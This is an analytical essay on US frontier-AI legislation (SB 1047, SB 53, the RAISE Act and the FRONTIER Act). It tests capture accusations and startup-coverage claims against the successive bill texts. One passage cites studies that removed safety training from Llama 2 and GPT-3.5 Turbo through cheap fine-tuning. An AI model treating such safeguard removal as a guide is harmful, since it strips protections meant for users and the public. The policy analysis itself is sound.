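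The newsletter's argument is stronger for emergency orders, which apply to all three tiers. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. OpenAI could survive 45 days without training a model, but a startup might lose its investors. Still, the Secretary could issue an order only if the model exceeded 10^26 operations and there was evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

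Between June and July, the sponsors narrowed the licensed assessment requirement to richer companies. The June discussion draft required licensed auditors for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that earned $600 million a year would have needed a licensed auditor under that draft, but not under the July bill. If the largest developers wanted licensed assessment as a barrier to smaller rivals, the change weakened that barrier.

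### David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" in a post on X. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

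Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks broadened the charge, this time without mentioning startups. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

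Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on the company's website that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them would make "no sense for us".

He slightly overstated the exemption, since frontier developers below that revenue still have lighter duties under SB 53. His point about customers is also incomplete. Anthropic gains when startups buy access to Claude, its AI model, but not when they train competing models, so a capture strategy could burden competitors while sparing customers.

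SB 53, however, gives a young competitor below the revenue threshold fewer duties than Anthropic. Amodei had earlier praised the bill for distinguishing between large and small companies, saying in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". Sacks could still be right about some other state law, since he blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" and not for one bill. To make that case, he would need to identify a law that Anthropic promoted and that burdens startups.

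In August 2026, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In September, according to amuse, Vice President JD Vance said he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

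### What the companies supported

The largest developers haven't acted as a bloc, and some have changed their positions.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against new state rules without naming the bill | Backed some provisions |
| Google | Raised objections and sought amendments | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear |
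| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Circulated its own draft |

It isn't clear where any of the four stood on the audit laws California passed in 2026, so those laws aren't evidence for either account.

The record on SB 1047 fits the argument about cover fairly well. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, which counts against the view that it would have benefited the largest developers. Meta also supported the AI Alliance, which opposed it too. Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, but only after legislators made changes that the company had helped shape. Even then, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he wasn't certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

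OpenAI's position in 2025 fits too. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that August, urging him to avoid regulations that might drive AI startups out of California. The state was then considering SB 53, which put its main duties on large developers like OpenAI. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said the letter was full of "misleading garbage about SB 53".

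By 2026 the evidence was less one-sided. OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report that amuse cites. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, had supported the June discussion draft.

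One would expect this if the rules were a barrier. But unlike SB 1047, the federal proposals also offered to override state laws. A company that dislikes regulation may still prefer one federal law to a different law in each state, for reasons unrelated to keeping startups out.

A large developer's support for regulation has other innocent explanations. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already pays for safety tests loses little when the law requires them, and it no longer has to compete with rivals that skip them. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, but so does the public if the tests are worth doing. Anthropic may also believe the danger is real, or expect some law to pass and want to influence it.

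A critic alleging capture would have to show that a company changed the rule to serve itself at the expense of rivals or the public. A large company's opposition to a rule is likewise weak evidence against capture. Meta might oppose a rule because it was expensive, even if it would cost a smaller competitor more in proportion to its size.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft federal bill. The draft is a better test than an endorsement because it shows what one of the largest developers asks for when it writes the rules.

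The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. It grew out of a framework that Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework applied to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or AI research spending exceeded $1 billion.

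If the draft keeps those thresholds, it would regulate some of Anthropic's smaller competitors more lightly than the FRONTIER Act would. A startup that earns $200 million and spends $500 million on AI each year would count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act after three years and need a yearly audit, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it. Anthropic's framework would, however, cover a laboratory that spent $1.2 billion a year and sold nothing, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in the bottom tier. Anthropic's thresholds therefore don't look like a plan to burden small companies, although they would apply to a well-funded rival before it had any customers.

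Critics mostly complained that the draft was too easy on Anthropic. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

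Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing one. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials much less power to write detailed rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought there could be a respectable reason for this, since a president might abuse those powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

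In 2024, Zvi dismissed the idea that SB 1047 served big technology companies. Later, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests ahead of safety by offering Congress a weak federal law in exchange for removing stronger state ones.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft was early language for discussion. As Zvi quotes him, he promised to revise it so that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

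If Zvi is right, this would be a different kind of regulatory capture from the one Sacks described. Anthropic would gain because the federal law required less of it than the states could, even if startups paid nothing to comply.

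## What the bill texts required of small developers

Whether a bill applies to a startup depends on its definitions. SB 1047 is harder to check than most bills because California's legislators amended it ten times between March and August 2024. Some opponents kept repeating claims after legislators had deleted the wording they were based on. Wiener sometimes described the latest wording as if it had been in the bill from the start.

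### How SB 1047 changed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, had no cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities). It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

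Under that text, a startup or university group whose model matched a very large one would have been covered however little it had spent. It would also have had to predict the model's test scores before training it. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining in advance that its model wouldn't have dangerous capabilities, but it had to certify the basis for that conclusion to a state agency under penalty of perjury. The claim that SB 1047 could directly cover small developers was therefore true of this version. The performance clause was still in the bill when Answer.AI published its objections in April.

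Any modified copy of someone else's model counted as a derivative, and derivatives were exempt from the main duties. The definition of "developer" also excluded end users and "an application developer using sourced models".

The performance clause stayed in the bill for about four months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis still described it, and legislators later narrowed it to models trained with enough compute to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) deleted the clause and added the $100 million floor. After that, nobody could come under the bill just by training an unusually efficient model.

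The same version created a new problem for companies that did a lot of fine-tuning. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute no longer counted as a derivative. But the definition of a covered model didn't make clear whether the company that fine-tuned it then had to count the original developer's compute and spending as its own. If so, a company could have taken on the full set of duties after spending about $25 million on fine-tuning.

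Legislators replaced that rule on 20 June. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, sets out the new wording. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The test did not include a minimum cost.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists further amendments on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Foley & Lardner (2024) quote the July definition, which kept both the 10^26 and $100 million tests for new models. The August amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy.

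| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuned models covered | Certificate under penalty of perjury | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No duties for derivatives | Yes | The model and all copies held by "a person" |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Unclear above 25 percent of the original compute | Yes | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster |
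| 20 June and 3 July | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controlled |
| As passed in August | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled |

### Wiener's letter and Andreessen Horowitz's reply

In a letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two firms that the bill didn't cover startups. He rejected their claims that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee harm and that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. He asked both firms for detailed proposals, which he said neither had sent.

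a16z (2024), as Andreessen Horowitz calls itself, replied on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He wrote that the firm's objections followed from "a plain reading" of the bill. The version in print was the one of 3 July, so that is the fair version to test him against.

Some of his objections depend on how startups grow, such as his claim that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Others concern what particular clauses meant, and reading the text can settle most of those.

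### Modifying a covered model

Ramaswamy's broadest claim was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. He correctly pointed out that the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum amount of compute or money. It included copies with one small change and even unmodified copies.

The bill gave duties to developers, not to everyone who had a derivative. Since June it had defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned one with enough compute to pass a separate threshold. The definition of a derivative extended the original developer's responsibilities to some modified copies, but making such a copy didn't by itself make someone a developer.

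The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the threshold was enormous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, and estimated that this came to about 200,000 tokens. For a model with 405 billion weights, training on that much text takes about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^5) ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations.

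One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would do that much arithmetic in about 20 minutes, although a model that large needs several chips to hold it. To reach 3 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly 60 million times as much text, which no hobbyist would do by accident.

Ramaswamy was right on a narrower point, that the fine-tuning test in the July version had no dollar floor. Wiener had written that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", though his letter mentioned elsewhere that "massive amounts of compute" spent on fine-tuning could also trigger the duties. Reaching the test's compute threshold would still have cost tens of millions of dollars, so the omission didn't expose a typical startup, but it could have mattered later as compute became cheaper.

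The August amendments fixed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model wasn't a developer and had no obligations.

Calvin also says a developer had to reach the whole fine-tuning threshold through its own work. This helped startups that used open-weight models, because they often can't find out how much a model was fine-tuned before its release. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from escaping the bill by secretly dividing one big fine-tuning job among themselves, and the bill's definition of a "person" included a group of people acting in concert. An open-source project that pooled more than $10 million for one large fine-tuning run might therefore have been covered as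 a group, but individual volunteers wouldn't have been covered for their own small experiments.

The same definition probably left out public universities. A developer had to be a "person", and the definition of that term listed individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is public, so it could have argued that it wasn't a developer even if it trained a model above both thresholds. Stanford, which is private, couldn't have made that argument. So Fei-Fei Li's concern about universities training much larger models could have applied to Stanford, her own university, but perhaps not to Berkeley.

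### Counting models that weren't covered

To show that the bill would soon apply to startups, Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. He named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and thought OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded it too.

He wrongly applied the lower threshold, which counted only the additional compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. These were base models, trained from scratch, and were covered only if training them took more than 10^26 operations. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of that threshold.

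Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations. If so, there was no public covered model to fine-tune, and the fine-tuning clause could not have applied to any startup that summer.

Ramaswamy's forecast that coverage would grow was more reasonable. He cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Meta, which had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for one model, would pass 10^26 in about eight months. This shows when Meta might be covered, but it doesn't show that a startup would be.

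He also compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that would now apply to smartphones. Those controls limited how many operations a computer could perform per second, while SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. An iPhone 14, which his letter says can perform 15.8 trillion operations per second, would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. The comparison still supports his point that fixed technical thresholds go out of date.

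### The new agency's power to widen coverage

From 2027, the July version would have let the proposed Frontier Model Division change the compute thresholds. Ramaswamy warned that the division could use this power to regulate more startups, and that the bill put no "requirements or guardrails" on the process.

Under the June amendments, the division's definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harm. These criteria left room for judgement, so a startup couldn't know exactly where the thresholds would be set. Legislators also created a board to supervise the division, with one seat for a member of the open-source community.

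For newly trained models, the $100 million cost floor limited the harm from a bad decision by the division. If the division had lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, a startup that trained a model for $5 million would still have been exempt, because only the legislature could change the cost floor. The committee cited this protection when it assured readers that the bill affected only very expensive models.

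That assurance didn't hold for fine-tuning, because the bill set no minimum cost for it before August. The division could have lowered the threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^22, an amount of computing that would cost about $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It would have needed evidence that such a low threshold reflected the science and the risk, but no spending minimum would have protected a startup. Andrew Ng's warning about the division was therefore sound.

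The August amendments removed the risk. They abolished the division and let California's existing Government Operations Agency set the compute thresholds, but no agency could change the new $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to the governor, both of the bill's dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation unless legislators passed a new law.

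### Perjury and founders

In June 2024 the bill did contain the perjury clause that Y Combinator's founders objected to, but their claim that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse was false. As Wiener said, perjury requires a person to state something under oath that they know to be untrue. A chief technology officer who honestly thought a model couldn't help with a cyberattack and turned out to be wrong would not have committed perjury, but one who certified that a test had found nothing dangerous after reading a report that it had could have.

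Andreessen Horowitz described the risk more accurately in its Q&A with Anjney Midha, where it wrote that a developer could go to jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency.

Ramaswamy accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but his complaint about the certificates was still reasonable. The July text required a senior officer to certify the nature and size of the harms a model might cause, and the risk that the company's safety plan wouldn't prevent them. Those were predictions, so Chris Lengerich's and Ng's objections to swearing to them still applied. Ramaswamy thought lawyers would tell startups to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates longer and less useful.

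His letter was out of date in objecting that developers had to certify the risks of their products "even before those products are made commercially available". The February text required a developer that wanted to avoid the other duties to submit a sworn statement before training. The June rewrite removed that procedure and made the first certificate due within 30 days after release.

The June rewrite also removed a protection for honest mistakes. Under the 5 June version, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the bill's requirements. The committee abolished the exemption, and this protection with it, because it made little sense to judge a model's abilities before the model existed.

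In August, legislators replaced the sworn certificate with an unsworn "statement of compliance". Calvin says the amended bill created no new criminal liability, although existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply. A senior officer would still have to sign the statement and assess the same risks. Ramaswamy's point about the cost of lawyers therefore still applied, but only to companies that trained or fine-tuned models above the thresholds.

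### Shutting down models outside the developer's control

Open-source developers' worries about the shutdown requirement were reasonable under the bill's first text, from February. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The text didn't say which person, so the original developer might have needed a way to stop copies on the home computer of anyone who had downloaded the weights.

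By 5 June, legislators had limited the shutdown requirement to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. Two weeks later, they changed the definition again, so that a developer had to be able to stop "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

Wiener told the firms that the shutdown requirement was never meant to apply to open-source models outside the developer's control, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". a16z replied that the wording on control applied only to derivatives, so a developer would still have to shut down the covered model itself after losing control of it.

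Ramaswamy had read the sentence correctly. But the bill also counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a hobbyist's downloaded copy fell under the clause that required control. The uncertainty was mainly about the original model, for example if the developer had sold it or someone had stolen it. The hobbyist had much less reason to worry in July than in February.

The final text removed the remaining doubt by requiring developers to be able to shut down only "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives they controlled.

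Whether a model was covered depended on planned compute and its price, which a company knows before training. But Ramaswamy also argued that developers couldn't know in advance whether a model would be covered, so they would have to build a kill switch into every model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could put the switch in the hardware used to train or run the model instead of in the model's code.

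### Lawsuits, vague words and computing clusters

Under the June amendments, the attorney general could seek a court order or damages in response to an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener therefore overstated one of his bill's protections when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe.

The June text also allowed the attorney general to seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost for a first violation, without having to show the same harm or threat. For a model that cost $100 million, the penalty could have reached $10 million. A startup that had spent most of its investors' money on one training run might have struggled to pay it. In August, legislators limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, though the bill still didn't require a catastrophe.

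The August amendments also dealt with some of the firm's complaints about cost and vague language:

- The July version required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk, and said only that this didn't mean certainty. The final version required "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases.
- Ramaswamy feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public records requests. The final version exempted the unredacted safety plans and audit reports from those requests.
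- An earlier clause required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform price schedules. Legislators removed it after startups and larger companies complained.

The bill covered a program only if it met compute and cost thresholds as well as the definition of "artificial intelligence." A startup's spam filter could meet the definition but fall far below the thresholds. Opponents still said the bill might cover ordinary software. Y Combinator gave Google's search algorithm as an example, and Ramaswamy thought the broad definition could include everyday tools.

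The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. The requirement applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A university running a few thousand chips for other people therefore had no duties under this clause.

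### The RAISE Act's clause on distilled models

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislators passed in June 2025, treated a model distilled from a larger frontier model as a frontier model too if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The Act included this test because a compute threshold alone would miss many small but capable models.

That test only decided which models counted. A company became a "large developer", with safety duties, only after spending more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The AI Alliance overlooked this spending threshold.

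Suppose a startup makes distilled models that each cost $5.2 million in compute. It would still be exempt after 19 models, having spent $98.8 million, but the 20th would bring its spending to $104 million and make it a large developer. A company that had already trained a $150 million model would be covered anyway, and the clause would add a $6 million distilled version of that model to the ones it had to assess. The clause mostly gave the largest developers more models to assess, without bringing in many new companies.

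A small company could become a large developer without training anything if it bought full ownership of a frontier model from a company that kept no rights to it. Downloading an open-weight model under an ordinary licence wouldn't count, because the original developer keeps ownership.

After the vote, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote on X that the Act could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. Bores, the Act's sponsor, disputed the criticism.

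The text supports part of each man's position. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, though a court could choose a much smaller penalty for a late form. But only companies that had spent over $100 million on compute could be fined. Clark's concern made sense for a company much smaller than Anthropic that had raised a few hundred million dollars, but not for academics, hobbyists or startups that buy access to Anthropic's models.

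The amendments that Governor Hochul later signed cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also replaced the $5 million test for distilled models and the $100 million spending test with the revenue threshold described earlier.

The change also made the Act stricter for some small companies. A startup that used efficient chips to perform slightly more than 10^26 operations for $80 million would have been exempt under the original Act because it had spent less than $100 million. Under the amended Act, it is a frontier developer with a few lighter duties, even if it has no revenue. The amendments spared somewhat larger startups the expensive duties.

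### What SB 53 requires below $500 million in revenue

Under California's SB 53, a startup that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year has four main obligations:

- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish the short report described earlier. It doesn't have to include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, as a larger company does.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
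- It mustn't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them.
- It mustn't punish or silence employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

Most reportable incidents under SB 53 involve actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A startup might therefore go years without a reportable incident, though it would still need someone who could recognise one.

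A smaller developer doesn't need a safety plan, and it doesn't have to send the state summaries of risks from its internal use of models or set up an anonymous reporting channel for employees. The section that sets fines of up to $1 million per violation applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller developer that doesn't publish its report has broken the law, but that section doesn't let the attorney general fine it. Its employees can still sue if they suffer retaliation.

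SB 53 also answers Guido Appenzeller's question about fine-tuning. A model's compute total includes its original training, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^22 of its own therefore isn't a frontier developer. The startup may still want a lawyer to confirm this, because the rule depends on reading two definitions together.

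Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, a date that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. But they also made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

### The claims compared with the texts

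"True until amended" means that the bill's wording once supported the claim, but legislators later changed it. If people kept making the claim after the change, the version column gives the earlier wording.

| Claim | Version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 could cover a cheap model because it performed well | 7 February 2024 | True until amended on 5 June |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model is subject to SB 1047 (a16z) | 3 July 2024 | False |
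| SB 1047 applies to fine-tuning regardless of its dollar cost (a16z) | 3 July 2024 | True until amended in August, but only above 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Three existing base models already exceeded the relevant threshold (a16z) | 3 July 2024 | False |
| The new agency could extend SB 1047 to cheaply trained new models | 3 July 2024 | False |
| The new agency could extend SB 1047 to cheap fine-tuning (Ng) | 20 June 2024 | True until amended in August |
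| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse (Y Combinator) | June 2024 | False |
| Officers could face criminal liability for false certificates (a16z) | 3 July 2024 | True until amended in August |
| Developers had to swear to risks before release (a16z) | 7 February 2024 | True until amended on 20 June, for developers seeking an exemption |
| The shutdown duty could apply to a covered model outside the developer's control (a16z) | 3 July 2024 | True until amended in August, but not for downloaded copies |
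| The attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe (Wiener) | 20 June 2024 | False |
| The RAISE Act binds anyone who spends over $5 million on a distilled model (AI Alliance) | June 2025 | False |
| RAISE Act fines were a risk to smaller companies (Clark) | June 2025 | True until amended, for companies that had spent over $100 million on compute |
| SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue (Amodei) | Final law, 2025 | False for developers above 10^26 operations, which keep the lighter duties |

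## How duties on the largest developers affect those who build on their models

A hobbyist who fine-tuned a downloaded model had no duties under any version of SB 1047, but could still have been unable to download the next model if its developer had decided that publishing the weights was too risky.

### From a duty on Meta to a missing model

The June 2024 text of SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached to its analysis, shows how duties on the largest developers could have affected those who build on their models. Suppose Meta had trained a model above both thresholds and wanted to publish the weights.

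1. Before release, Meta would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.
2. It would have needed reasonable safeguards against such harm, both for the model and for its derivatives. These included copies that other people fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.
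3. If an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm, Meta couldn't release the model.
4. After publication, Meta could neither see nor reverse what strangers did to their copies, so it had to judge their likely changes in advance.
5. If Meta's managers weren't satisfied, they could order more tests, remove dangerous material from the training data, publish a smaller model, or keep the weights private and sell access.

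Small developers would have lost something only if Meta had chosen one of the last two options. A startup would then have had to pay Meta for access or use a weaker model, and a researcher couldn't have examined the stronger model's weights.

The duty for derivatives also closed a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most requirements, even if the original developer owned them. The committee pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware, and claim the exemption for the copy. Its amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

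Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe a choice between regulating the many people who modify models and regulating the few companies that supply them. They warn that regulating suppliers may encourage them to be "overly restrictive", but still expect it to be necessary, because modifiers could otherwise undo the safety measures that the law requires of suppliers.

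### How little fine-tuning it takes

The committee assessed the bill favourably but found a serious weakness in its fine-tuning threshold. A company remained responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much compute as the original training used. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote.

The committee cited leaked specifications that put GPT-4's original training at about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times the roughly 200,000 it thought could begin to change a model's behaviour. It cautioned that the leak might not be entirely reliable, but even a tenfold error wouldn't matter much here.

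A change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. Training on two hundred thousand tokens might teach a model to answer in legal French, but it can also teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. Williams and colleagues cite *BadLlama*, which removed most of the safety training from a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200. They also cite a study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for under 20 cents.

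Meta could prepare for that kind of change by removing the refusals from its own model before release and testing what it could then do. An earlier version of SB 1047 called for something like this, since it counted dangerous abilities that outside experts could bring out through fine-tuning.

It's much harder to prepare for a modifier who adds an ability the original model lacked. If a laboratory fine-tuned the model on unpublished virology data, Meta could not test the result in advance. The committee's doubt is strongest in this case, although it described the company's duty as "guaranteeing" safety, when the bill required only reasonable assurance.

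The committee proposed letting a state agency lower the threshold later. A lower threshold would have made regulated developers of more of the startups that modified Meta's models, shifting responsibility for those modified copies from Meta to the startups.

### The modifier's side of the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B, though not a covered model, again gives a sense of scale. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens takes about

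6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 operations.

At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, this job would take about 1,700 chip-hours and cost $3,400. It would use 5,000 times as much text as the committee thought could begin to change a model's behaviour, but only about 1/12,000 of the compute needed to reach SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

Nearly all fine-tuning by small developers would have fallen into this gap, where the modifier owed the state nothing and the original developer had to consider the result. Startups and hobbyists make most derivatives, so the bill's lighter treatment of derivatives helped them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, described nearly the opposite in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, complaining that the bill held frontier models to stricter standards than derivatives, which it said were "favored by large companies".

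The same page quotes a better objection from Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He said open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". "Any" was too strong, because a developer that had taken reasonable precautions could defend itself. But he had a point about "indefinite", because the June text required a developer to certify its compliance every year for as long as the model was available for public use. A company can stop certifying a closed model by retiring it, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied, so on a literal reading an open-source developer might have had to keep certifying forever.

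### Duties that fall hardest on open release

Several other duties in the June text were also harder to meet for a company that published its weights.

| Duty | If the company keeps the weights | If the company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unsafe modification | It can screen customers' fine-tuning data and refuse a job | It loses control once someone downloads a copy |
| Make the model's actions traceable to it, as far as reasonably possible | It can log requests and mark the outputs | Modifiers can often remove the marks |
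| Report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them | It can monitor use on its own servers | It mostly depends on outsiders to tell it |
| Be able to shut the model down | It can stop every copy it runs | It can stop its own copies, and had no duty to stop downloaded ones |

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, published in *Science* in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere argue that a rule can burden open models much more than closed ones without mentioning them. One of their main examples is liability for downstream harm, because the developer of an open model can't supervise its users. Another is requirements to mark AI-generated content, since someone who modifies the model may remove the marking. They also worry that publishing training data makes it easier for copyright owners to sue developers.

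Their argument is about costs and doesn't show that open models deserve an exemption. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's inability to supervise users is a reason for more caution before release. The authors want policymakers to compare that danger with what people could already do using technology such as a search engine.

The June text partly did this by excluding harm from information a model provided if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". Meta, for example, wouldn't have been responsible if its open model had repeated a textbook and a criminal had used the information to cause harm.

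### The EU's one-third rule

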